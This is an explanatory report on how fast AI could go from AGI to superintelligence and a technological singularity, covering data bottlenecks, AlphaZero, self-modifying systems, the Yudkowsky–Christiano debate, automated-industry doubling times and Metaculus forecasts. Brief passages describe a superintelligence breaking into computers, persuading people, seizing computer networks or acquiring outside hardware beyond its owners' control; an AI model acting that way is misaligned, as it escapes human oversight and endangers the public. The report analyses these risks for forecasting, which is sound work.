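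Forethought expects a learning method discovered inside a data centre to work outside it too. A network trained to play chess is bad at Go, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, produced networks that mastered each game. The AI could also make some of its own data by generating mathematical problems and keeping only the solutions that pass a check, or by thinking for a long time about a task and training its successor on the result.

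Forethought concedes that the need for data would slow improvement in at least two ways. Laboratories currently improve their data partly by paying experts for demonstrations, which stops helping once the AI is better than the experts. Also, today's models understand today's research methods because people have written millions of posts and programs about them. When an AI invents a new method, no such material exists, so the AI may be worse at using that method than at using existing ones. Forethought argues that these problems would affect every round about equally, so each round might take 50% longer but would still be shorter than the one before.

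If every round in Solomonoff's example takes 50% longer, the rounds last 3 years, 18 months, 9 months and so on. The total rises from four years to six, but the singularity still happens. If every round instead needs an extra month for collecting data, no round can be shorter than a month, and there is no singularity. Forethought's argument works for delays that shrink as the AI gets faster, but not for observations that take a fixed amount of time.

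Reed thinks many of the delays are fixed in this way, even in AI research. According to Transformer, he believes that running huge computing clusters and producing chips depend on knowledge nobody has written down. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he would expect months of recording before anyone could begin, followed by a failed first attempt. Such delays could lengthen takeoff by several years. He also doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing the new learning methods that are supposed to solve the problem.

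People who build training data already see shortages. Peter McIntyre, whose company makes practice environments for AI laboratories, told the publication Transformer that the work depends on a small number of experts and that rushing it produces "slop". His experience shows how hard the work is with current methods, but an AGI could by definition do much of what those experts do.

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. According to Ord, where no reliable check exists, current systems might stay below human level even with unlimited computing power, so better hardware and software efficiency might not solve the problem.

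Forethought seems to have the better argument about AI research, because the laboratory can watch its AI at work all day, correct its mistakes and test most new ideas on its own computers. Reed's objection is stronger for jobs outside the laboratory, where results come slowly and much of the knowledge is unwritten. Forethought assumes a method that learns as efficiently as people do, and still expects collecting the data for the wider economy to take a few months. An AI might become superhuman at AI research well before then, but it would take longer to become superintelligent in nearly all domains if it needed that data first.

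## Which mechanisms could produce superintelligence in hours or days?

With present methods, a takeoff of hours or days seems infeasible, because pretraining alone takes about three months. People have proposed four ways it could still happen. A single training run might take a system from below the range of human ability to above it. A new learning method might need far less hardware than laboratories already own. A system might rewrite itself without retraining. Or researchers might supply the one ability that an otherwise superhuman system lacks.

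### One training run that crosses the human range

The usual precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it started from random moves, knowing only the rules, and overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none.

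AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used this output to look ahead and find better moves. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict each game's result. A better network made the search stronger, which produced better games for the network to learn from. Training updated the network's weights about 21 times a second.

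If a general AI could learn like this, takeoff would need only one training run or part of one. But the training tasks would have to cover most of what a superintelligence does, and a computer would have to score them.

Four hours also understates the computation involved, because AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to generate its games. One such chip would have needed more than two years. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the number of games at about 20 million. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 2,300 years to play that many.

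Chess suits this kind of learning unusually well because a computer can simulate a game perfectly and the rules determine who won. An AI could make billions of attempts in game-like environments, as Transformer notes, but it can't practice running a company for decades that many times.

AlphaZero's four hours of training covered a range of chess ability that the field had taken decades to cross. But the field's own progress from human level to superhuman level took much longer than four hours. Deep Blue had beaten the human world champion twenty years earlier, and AlphaZero's method came out of DeepMind's work on Go.

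The time a single training run would take to go from AGI to superintelligence depends on how much more training superintelligence requires. Suppose it requires F times as much training as AGI, and the hardware stays the same. A run that reaches superintelligence after time T would then reach AGI after T/F, so the interval is T × (1 − 1/F).

| F | Interval in a 90-day run | Interval in a 3-day run |
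| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.03 | 2.6 days | 2 hours |
| 2 | 45 days | 36 hours |
| 30 | 87 days | 2.9 days |

AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, gives a rough idea of F for Go. In one run, it was about as good as the world's thousandth-best player at roughly hour 15 and better than the best by roughly hour 40, which is less than a threefold increase in training time. Going from a skilled amateur to far beyond the best human would probably take 30 to 300 times as much computing. If general intelligence is similar, nearly all of a three-month run would fall between AGI and superintelligence. The laboratory would probably also have built an AGI earlier, with a much smaller run. A jump within days therefore requires a run that lasts only days, or an F very close to 1.

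The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes allows for such a jump in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Today's language models learn mostly by imitating human-written text, so he thinks they gain human knowledge quickly but then have no clear way to go much further. Reaching human level is hard for a system that learns from scratch, like AlphaZero, but the same process can carry it past that level with a little more training. Byrnes wouldn't rule out that the first training run to show a method is clearly relevant to AGI could also be the first to reach superintelligence, perhaps in the same week.

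Laboratories save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they could look directly for a jump in ability within a single run. Byrnes's case would become much stronger if the copies from one run went from below expert level to far above it on open-ended work, especially if smaller runs had given little sign of this. It would become weaker if each larger run kept producing a model only somewhat better than the last.

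### A learning method that needs far less hardware

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI than language models, which he believes lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He offers the human brain as proof that such a core exists. In his view, the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm in about 100 million repeating units. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet people invented farming, science and computers without any change to that design.

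He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could run such a system at human level and speed, and could even train it from scratch. Training would take a thousandth of the computing power that laboratories used for language models in 2022.

If Byrnes is right, there is an enormous *compute overhang*, meaning hardware that already exists and that a new AI method could use at once. A laboratory with a better method would normally need time to get enough chips to exploit it fully, but in this case the chips that companies bought for language models would be far more than the method needs. Byrnes expects them to be enough for hundreds of millions of human-level systems.

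He thinks it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a first version that is clearly relevant to AGI to superintelligence, whereas he reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions. In calendar time, he expects this to take between almost nothing and two years. He also guesses that each training run would take a couple of weeks, so a project that needed two or three runs would last a month or more.

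Hours or days are therefore at the extreme low end of his range. Sixty people could do thirty person-years of work in six months, but finishing it in three days would take about 3,650 people who never had to wait for one another. A two-week training run would have to go about 100 times faster to finish in three and a half hours, although some of its calculations can't start until others have finished.

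Critics expect a crude version of the method to come first. If the earliest working version needed a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain, a company with a large data centre could still use it, perhaps together with language models. That version might automate much of AI research long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Evolution is some evidence for this view. It works through small changes that are mostly useful in themselves, so the brain's algorithm probably contains several innovations, which researchers could find one at a time.

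Byrnes answers that the early versions would look unimpressive next to language models, so few people would use or even notice them. By the time the method could do something that language models can't, it would be almost finished. He can't think of anything that could hold it back after that, even through hundreds of person-years of further work.

One candidate is a rapid gain in efficiency, but cutting the method's computing needs a thousandfold might take years of ordinary research, as similar gains have for language models. Byrnes thinks language models went through a long series of improvements because they depend on data and computing power, and that a brain-like system wouldn't share this dependence. He may be right, but no one has built such a system, so slow gains seem at least as likely as fast ones.

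A jump to superintelligence that takes only days could still come long after AGI. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026) argues that AGIs built with present methods will think 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people but learn slowly, gaining deep new skills only when someone builds the next model, which takes weeks to months. Someone could invent a far more efficient way of learning at any time, and it would spread quickly because the hardware already exists. But slow-learning AGIs might not be much better than people at inventing it. The post gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032, but also says it is possible that nothing substantially new will appear until the 2040s. In that case, superintelligence would arrive more than a decade after AGI.

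A small system could provide evidence for this mechanism if it learned many unrelated skills from as little experience as people need and kept improving when given more hardware. If such systems instead spent years as useful but limited products, the critics would look right.

### A system that rewrites itself

A system that could improve its own code or weights directly would not have to wait for a new training run. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a nuclear reactor to explain why such delays matter. Each neutron in a pile of uranium can cause fissions that release more neutrons. The reaction grows if k, the average number of neutrons that each one leads to, is above 1.

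In the first human-made reaction of this kind, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons released late, when fission products broke down. If k had been 1.0006 without those late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

So with the same k, the reaction would have grown 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, for instance by rewriting its own software, instead of waiting for new chip factories. He doesn't argue that AI must behave like uranium. In his scenario, an AI could also acquire more computers from outside.

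He set out three possible outcomes:

- In an *intelligence fizzle*, each gain takes exponentially more work. If w units of work bring an improvement of log w, then 1,000 units bring 6.908. Adding that improvement to the original 1,000 units raises the total only to 6.915.
- In an *intelligence combustion*, AI steadily speeds up the growth of the whole economy, but no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
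- In an *intelligence explosion*, the first system that can keep improving itself quickly goes far beyond human level.

Self-editing would probably take many rounds, because most edits bring small gains. A thousandfold improvement requires about 140 rounds at 5% each, or about 700 at 1%. To finish within three days, the system would have about half an hour for each 5% round or six minutes for each 1% round.

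The AI would also have to test its edits, or harmful ones would pile up. By ordinary statistical standards, detecting a small gain, such as a success rate rising from 50% to 51%, takes about 39,000 separate tasks for each version. Many copies could do these at the same time, but a test still takes as long as its longest task. If the tasks that matter take an hour, 140 rounds of testing take nearly six days and 700 take about a month.

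A more basic problem is that nobody knows how to make large improvements to current systems in this way. Their abilities depend on billions of weights, and researchers understand the role of very few of them. Rewriting only the software around a model soon stops helping, as Ord argued. Training is the only reliable way to change the weights, so a system that "edits" them may just be retraining itself.

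A more capable AI might understand its own weights much better than people do. Yudkowsky also points out that humans invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the algorithms their brains use. An AI could make all three kinds of change to itself, so he expects it to improve much faster than humanity has. This is a good reason to expect large gains from self-modification, but it doesn't show that each change would take minutes instead of months.

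AlphaZero became a superhuman player through hundreds of thousands of small updates, but it never changed its own learning rule. A system that made a hundred useful edits in a row to its learning rule, without the gains shrinking, would be strong evidence for this mechanism. The gains would have to carry over to unfamiliar tasks, since a system can easily get better at one test while getting worse at others.

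### One last missing ability

Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, describes a jump to superintelligence that would take hours or days. Current models already know far more than any person and think much faster, and Tyre considers their working memory effectively superhuman too. If they lack only one ingredient of general intelligence, the first AGI will have all these advantages from the start. Even a crude version might then be the most capable mind on Earth, and it could copy itself a million times.

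The missing ability might be to keep learning on the job or to have original ideas. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* describes a hypothetical system that can do a familiar task in minutes or hours that would take a person a thousand years, but can't come up with a new idea. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested were a much milder example, since they were good at engineering but had poor research judgement.

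A single weak ability can hold back all the others. Suppose a project has twenty steps, each needing a different ability, and every step has to succeed. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time at nineteen of them and 1% of the time at the last will complete about 1% of its projects. If an upgrade raises only the last figure, to 99%, the system will complete 97%.

This takes only one round. If the missing ability comes from new software around an existing model, the round could last hours. Further training would take days or weeks, and a new pretraining run would take months.

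But the jump can only be as sudden as the rate at which AI gains the missing ability. If success at the last step rises from 1% to 99% over three years, the share of completed projects also rises over three years. Big advances in AI have usually come gradually. For example, OpenAI had a prototype of its reasoning models by November 2023, well before it released the first one.

Tyre answers that a laboratory would be tempted to use a promising technique straight away in a bigger model or a longer training run. The first large system to use the technique could then be far better than the small ones in which researchers tested it.

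The speed also depends on how much the new system could reuse from existing models. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree that runs from neural networks in the 1950s, through the transformer (the basis of today's language models) in 2017, to long chains of reasoning in 2024. An AGI that branched off recently could inherit most of what today's models know, as Tyre's scenario requires, while one that branched off much earlier might have to start from scratch, as Byrnes expects.

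The result might also not be a superintelligence. A system with vast knowledge, great speed and the judgement of a typical expert would outperform people at many tasks, but might not greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all domains.

Researchers can test this idea now by studying how current systems fail. One new ability could fix failures on very different long tasks if they share a cause, but it would do little if they have many unrelated causes.

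### Does a slightly worse version always come first?

All four mechanisms involve a sudden jump, and people have long disagreed about whether to expect one. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in a series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Scott Alexander summarises their positions in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people invent things over decades and each invention makes others possible. Yudkowsky thought the change could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

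Christiano later became the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, although Alexander reports that Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He argues that before people can build something impressive, they can usually build a slightly worse version. If that version is nearly as useful, someone will build it first. An AI just short of superintelligence would therefore already be changing the world.

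Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. AI will take over the research when it becomes about as fast as people, because if it were much faster, it would have taken over sooner. Improvement would therefore start at roughly the human pace. He has suggested that AI might double the speed of research, double it again after six months, and again after another three. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take just under two years. Even this gradual path ends with very rapid change, since the eighth doubling takes only about three days.

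Yudkowsky replies that a worse version can exist without having much effect. An hour before the 1942 reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost the same pile of uranium, but its neutron level rose a little and then levelled off instead of continuing to climb. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from 5 to 15, but going from 66 to 200 transforms society. Steady progress could therefore take people by surprise, although the decisive step in this example still takes a year.

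Both sides can accept that a slightly worse AI comes first, but they disagree about how much earlier it comes and how much it can do. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make someone very rich, though he lists a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions. AI companies continually train and test new models, so with present methods it would be surprising if a useful AGI appeared only hours before a superintelligence. Christiano's argument is less convincing for a new method that few people are working on.

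Christiano also makes one exception, for a case where people have AI that could speed up AI research but refuse to use it, and then change their minds. He thinks a hard takeoff would then be very likely.

### What the step from chimpanzees to humans shows

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a threshold is human evolution. Human brains are only three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have built reactors and spacecraft. He also argues that progress didn't become much harder, because evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

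Christiano replies that natural selection never rewarded chimpanzees for inventing technology, so that ability could appear suddenly, as a side effect of something else. AI companies, by contrast, choose designs for their usefulness, so they should find moderately useful ones much earlier.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo considered this objection in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*. He imagined breeding monkeys by always selecting those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. If Christiano is right, the monkeys should progress much more smoothly than human ancestors did, but Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that their progress would be similar. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he called such arguments quite speculative and said they made him only a little more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

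Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the jump in human abilities to humans passing on much of what they learned. Other animals also learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die. Passing on knowledge let human abilities grow far faster than human genes changed. AI developers already preserve what their models learn in training, so they can't get the same gain again. However, today's models keep little of what they learn while people use them, and fixing that might produce a smaller version of the human jump.

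The comparison of brain sizes is also weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky himself thinks brains grew because extra brain tissue became more valuable, presumably as its wiring improved. He doesn't treat the growth as direct evidence of how much intelligence extra size brings. Tripling an AI's computing power might therefore add much less intelligence than the tripling of our ancestors' brain size seems to have added.

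Human evolution is reasonable evidence that intelligence can have thresholds. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took more than a million years, so we can't use it to predict whether an AI would cross a threshold in days or years.

### Which mechanisms need new methods?

Researchers would have to replace present training methods to build a system that learns as efficiently as a brain or, in practice, one that greatly improves itself by editing its weights. Current models can already rewrite the software around them, however. A single training run could use laboratories' existing reinforcement learning methods, but it would then take weeks or months and might not help much with work that is hard to score.

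Adding a last missing ability is the most plausible of the four routes to superintelligence within days of AGI, mainly because most of the progress would already have happened. It requires the smallest change, perhaps one new technique added to models much like today's.

| Mechanism | Rounds needed | Time per round | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One training run across the human range | One, or part of one | Weeks to months now; AlphaZero took hours | Whether this kind of learning works without automatic scores |
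| A far more efficient learning method | One to a few | About two weeks, by Byrnes's guess | Whether cruder versions would come years earlier |
| A system that rewrites itself | About 140 for a thousandfold gain at 5% each | Minutes to hours, including tests | Whether the gains continue |
| One last missing ability | One | Hours for new software, weeks to months for training | Whether the ability arrives suddenly and completes a superintelligence |

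## How long would a technological singularity take after superintelligence?

If one of these mechanisms took a laboratory from AGI to superintelligence in a week, the rest of the world would still have the same power stations, factories, hospitals and laws. The new system might design a promising cancer drug in an afternoon, but doctors would need years to learn whether patients who take it live longer. If it designed a better chip, somebody would still have to build a factory to make it.

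Other changes could spread within days, because a superintelligence could use existing networks to rewrite software, trade shares, persuade people or break into computers, if its owners let it or failed to stop it. How soon a singularity follows therefore depends on how much of the world has to change physically. Forecasters who overlook the delay between building an AI and its effects on the world can seem to disagree when they don't. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher expects AGI by 2030 and an economist expects no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right.

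### Signs of a transformed world

Christiano's test for slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. That first one-year doubling can also serve as a marker for the singularity. AI Impacts quotes a second part of the test, that output should also double over eight years before it first doubles within two.

Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson puts today's doubling time at fifteen years, or nearly 5% growth a year. That is slower than the 6.3 years Bostrom took from Hanson's earlier work. Hanson also says that the moves from foraging to farming and from farming to industry each took less time than one doubling of the old economy. If that held again, the next transition would take less than fifteen years, but two cases are very little evidence.

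One objection to Christiano's test is that AI could develop gradually and still appear suddenly in the output figures. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, describes an AI sector that grows steadily but is too small to matter until it is about to overtake everything else. A comment on the post responds with a numerical example. Suppose human output is 100, AI can replace people at any task, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 and the total goes from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 1 to 100 and the total from 101 to 200. With a little human growth added, that is a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow under the test.

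The answer is different if AI output grows tenfold a year. Total output then first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 12.5 to 125, after rising only about 12% over the previous four years. The answer changes when AI output grows roughly threefold a year.

Output figures can also understate a transformation. If half of what people buy became almost free and the other half kept its price, the whole basket would cost half as much, so measured output would only about double, however cheap the first half became. Physical quantities avoid this problem. Useful ones include energy production, the number of robots, and the time robots and factories take to double their own numbers.

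### How fast automated factories could copy themselves

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has made some of the most detailed estimates of that doubling time. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work but never becomes superintelligent and invents no new technology. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots, because doing every remote job already requires real-time control and spatial reasoning. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

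Extra factories are of little use today without workers to run them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment replaces things that have worn out. If machines could do all the work, industry could build its own workforce and put most of its output into growth. Its growth rate would then depend on how quickly factories, mines and power stations can produce more of themselves.

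Binder calculates this from US government tables for 2017, which show what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, together with data on the equipment each one holds. If industry continuously adds new equipment at a rate of 59% of its existing stock a year, after replacing what wears out, it doubles in ln 2 / 0.59, or about 1.2 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series in which he sets out the details, adds one obstacle at a time:

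| What the estimate includes | Doubling time, factories staffed day and night | Doubling time, no downtime at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and chips | 11 months | 7 months |
| Plus costlier mining and fuel | 12 months | 7 months |
| Plus delays in delivery and construction | 14 months | 9 months |
| Plus a share of output for people to consume | 26 months | 15 months |

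Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two columns, since robots can do maintenance quickly but machines still have to cool down. Energy matters more than the cost of the robots, which has little effect. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and today's solar panels take a lot of capital.

These figures assume complete automation and owners who want to expand as fast as they can. A reader who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse, 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the tables are good evidence about steel and machine tools but don't show whether AI will be able to do every job in a steelworks.

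### Why the first doubling takes longest

Today's economy is built to serve people, so it produces the wrong mix of goods for rapid growth. Machinery is about 1% of US output, but it would be about 17% in the fastest-growing economy Binder could construct from the same industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long the shift would take if people's consumption never fell below its present level. Under that constraint, energy production, which Binder considers the best single measure of the economy's size, can't double within two years of full automation. If half of all output is invested and new capital takes half a year to become productive, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again.

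Growing a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, which would take ten years at one year each, but longer starting from today's economy. Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output is one doubling every 20 months. At that rate, the eight doublings after the two slow ones would take about 13 years, for a total of 20 years. This would probably be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, since energy production doubles over a four-year interval well before it could double in one year.

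A superintelligence would presumably find better methods than those of 2017. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a version without the buildings and services that exist only for human workers, with a doubling time of about seven months. A superintelligence also wouldn't have to wait for robots. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the industrial explosion into three phases: AI that directs human workers, then autonomous factories that copy themselves, and finally manufacturing with atomic precision.

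### Could industry double in weeks?

Binder estimates that fully automated industry would double in about a year, and he lists a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought among those that roughly agree. But Forethought expects the doubling time to fall as industry grows, and Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week. The reasoning relies on Wright's law, the observation that each doubling of the total number of units ever made tends to cut the cost of the next unit by a similar percentage. If robots and factories become cheaper to make, the same amount of industry can build a copy of itself sooner.

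Suppose industry first takes one year to double in size, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The doubling time then falls to a week after about 18 doublings, which take just under five years. By then, industry is more than 200,000 times its original size.

Space would run out first if the energy came from solar panels on land. Binder's figures imply that covering all land with panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or about 330 times what the world uses now. That allows just over eight doublings of energy use, and after eight doublings, the doubling time in this example is still two months. Growing further would require nuclear power, panels at sea or in space, or much more output from each unit of energy. A superintelligence might learn ten times as much from every robot it built, but this would be equivalent to starting about three doublings ahead, which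 would roughly halve the doubling time once.

New designs could also speed up growth directly. Binder looked for the physical limit by asking how soon a solar power system could generate the energy needed to build another one. Today's panels take about a year, partly because manufacturers make them to last for decades. With help from an AI model, he designed a system of thin plastic film, batteries and power lines that would last only one year. Even with lines 1,000 kilometres long, it would generate enough energy to build another in about ten days.

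That alone would allow a doubling every seven days. Counting the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and construction and processing delays raise it to 16. Across several designs and a wide range of transport delays, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month. This is a limit on how fast the energy supply could grow, and the rest of the economy could grow more slowly. Binder thinks robots and chips might be the real constraint, since they need much longer supply chains than panels.

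### Molecular machines and living factories

In the fastest scenarios, molecular manufacturing replaces ordinary factories. Tiny machines would build products, including copies of themselves, with atomic precision. Rapid self-copying already occurs in nature. According to Binder, the fastest algae double every couple of hours, fast enough to multiply a thousandfold in less than a day.

However, algae can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or carry energy over long distances. Artificial molecular machines might be able to, but Binder argues they would still face physical limits. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a battery of a given weight can store, and long power lines need a lot of metal however they are built. A molecular economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would therefore take weeks to double. If it did everything locally,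 without transporting energy, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

| Doubling time | Time for thousandfold growth | Where such a doubling time might apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 10 years | Full automation with present methods |
| 1 month | 10 months | Slow end of Binder's limits for advanced solar power |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | The fast case Forethought discusses |
| 3 days | 1 month | Molecular manufacturing that does everything locally |
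| 2 hours | 20 hours | Algae, which can't run an economy |

Animals might get around some of the algae's limitations. A commenter on Forethought's *The industrial explosion* points out that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, and that metamorphosis turns one body into another. The commenter imagines engineered flies that multiply and then merge into large living robots, which build ordinary mines and factories. This would avoid the long supply chains that slow the production of metal robots.

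Starting from a single fly would take far more than ten doublings, though. A fly weighs about a milligram, so reaching a billion tonnes would take about 60 doublings, or two to six months. The flies would also need an enormous amount of feed, and most crops yield only one or two harvests a year.

The bigger uncertainty is how long the first working replicator would take to develop. No one has built a general-purpose molecular factory or an insect that turns into a construction robot, and a design that works in a simulation can fail in a test tube. A superintelligence might need fewer experiments than people do, because it would learn more from each one, and it might be able to run thousands at once. Tests on things that reproduce in hours can also be quick. A development time of months is therefore more believable than it would be for a human team, but a superintelligence would still need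 to run tests. If development took two years and each doubling took three days, expanding a working system a thousandfold would add only about a month.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Many economists expect much slower change, because production depends on many steps that can't fully replace one another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow steps "weak links" and argue that they restrain explosive growth. In their preliminary estimates for the United States, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines, so the tasks that people still do increasingly hold back total output.

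Jones and Tonetti assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. If it is 0.5 and tasks that only people can do account for a share s of the economy, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/s, even if AI makes everything else unlimited.

| Share of the economy that only people can do | Maximum growth in output |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 20% | 5 times |
| 5% | 20 times |
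| 0.1% | 1,000 times |

This calculation is based on the same number of people doing those tasks throughout. Binder replies that workers who lose other jobs to AI could take up these tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. He also argues that jobs such as babysitting and singing don't limit how many robots a factory can make.

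Both sides could be right about different quantities. Factories might multiply while the value of total output grows far more slowly, because people mostly want things that machines can't provide. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* combines these views, predicting an intelligence explosion and a large acceleration in science and technology but arguing that explosive economic growth is unlikely to follow. A weak link in the industrial supply chain, such as a repair that no robot could do or a permit that only an official could grant, would hold back the factories too.

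### How much institutions could delay it

Delays matter more the faster industry could otherwise grow. In Binder's model, a two-year delay before each new building becomes useful lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to about 17. If industry could otherwise double every three days, a two-year delay on all new capacity would lengthen the doubling time to more than four months. Thousandfold growth would then take over three and a half years instead of a month. Slow permits would therefore have little effect on a gradual industrial expansion but would rule out the fastest kind, unless the superintelligence or its owners could ignore them.

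Adoption can take longer still. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American manufacturing, where productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They warn against assuming that AI will be as slow. Software can reach users almost instantly (ChatGPT had 100 million within two months), and a capable AI could help people adopt it.

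Smith gives a different account of adoption on Noahpinion, in which a technology often does little for productivity until it is useful enough to adopt, and then changes the places that adopt it very quickly. He calls these bursts "little local Singularities". If industries reach that point at different times, each can change abruptly while the economy as a whole changes gradually. A superintelligence might bring many industries to that point at once, making the overall change much more sudden than electrification was.

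Governments might also forbid the expansion. Binder expects bans to fail eventually because any country that allowed automated industry would become vastly richer, and even an agreement between the United States and China would have to bind every other country. But bans could still delay the growth even if they eventually failed. Governments that controlled a scarce input, such as the machines that print advanced chips, could hold up other countries for years.

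### When the economy changes first

None of Binder's basic estimates requires superintelligence. Enough copies of a human-level AI could transform the economy if they had robots to operate. World output might double within a year without any single system being much better than the best human scientists. A technological singularity would then come before superintelligence, if superintelligence came at all.

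Vladimir Nesov works out such a history in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*. It begins with the slow-learning AGIs described earlier, which arrive between 2028 and 2032. They make robots generally useful within two or three years, and manufacturers spend another three to five years converting factories to build these robots. By 2034 to 2039, automated industry can produce as much computing hardware as human industry. If automated industry then doubles every year, it can support a thousand times as much hardware by 2044 to 2050.

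In Nesov's scenario, this hardware trains each new model a thousand times faster. The AGIs can then do centuries' worth of research in months and discover whatever superintelligence requires. He intends these dates as an upper bound, since the discovery could come sooner.

Commenters disputed several steps. One expected investors to mass-produce robots before they became profitable, as happened with AI data centres. That would bring the whole sequence forward by a few years. Another doubted that the supply of computing power would slow as much as Nesov assumes. His upper bound could also be too early, for a reason the commenters didn't raise. As Trammell pointed out, some calculations in a training run have to wait for others, so a thousand times as many chips wouldn't necessarily make the run a thousand times shorter.

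The order depends on whether AI software or physical industry takes longer to improve after AGI. In Binder's model, energy production takes about four years to double for the first time, and growth takes several more years to approach its maximum rate. Superintelligence would therefore probably come first if takeoff lasted less than about four years. For Nesov's order to hold, AGIs would have to work on software research for a decade or more without a decisive breakthrough. That is possible, particularly if progress depends on ever more hardware, but it seems less likely.

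### A singularity without any delay

If "singularity" means the end of predictability, as it did for Vinge, it may arrive at the same time as superintelligence. Predicting a war, an election or a share price would then require guessing what the superintelligence was going to do, even if factories had not yet changed.

This view is most convincing if the system can act freely. If its owners kept it sealed off and asked it only to prove theorems, most forecasts about the outside world would stay as accurate as before. Even a superintelligence that could act freely wouldn't make everything unpredictable at once, since wheat would still take months to grow. But it could take control of computer networks, or give a small group decisive military power, long before world output doubled. People who waited for growth statistics to show a singularity would then notice it too late to influence it.

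## What lengths do forecasters give, and how should they be read?

Most forecasters predict when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, and few predict the time between them. The Metaculus question from casens asks for that interval. By July 2025, 320 people had answered it, and their combined forecast had a median of about 30 months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. The forecast gave a 25% chance of less than about eight months and a 25% chance of more than ten years.

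### How the Metaculus forecasts have moved

Eight months earlier, when 283 people had answered casens's question, the median was a year longer. A related question is about the first superintelligent *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions.

| What follows weak AGI | Date of forecast | Median | Lower and upper quartiles | Chance of less than about a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligent AI | November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12.1 and 141.6 months | 2.1% |
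| Superintelligent AI | July 2025 | 29.9 months | 8.2 and 120 months | 1.2% |
| Superintelligent oracle | March 2025 | 19.1 months | 5 and 97.8 months | 3.1% |

By October 2025 the median forecast had risen slightly, to 32.6 months for casens's question and 22.4 months for the oracle question. All these forecasts predate METR's study of Anthropic, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would answer now.

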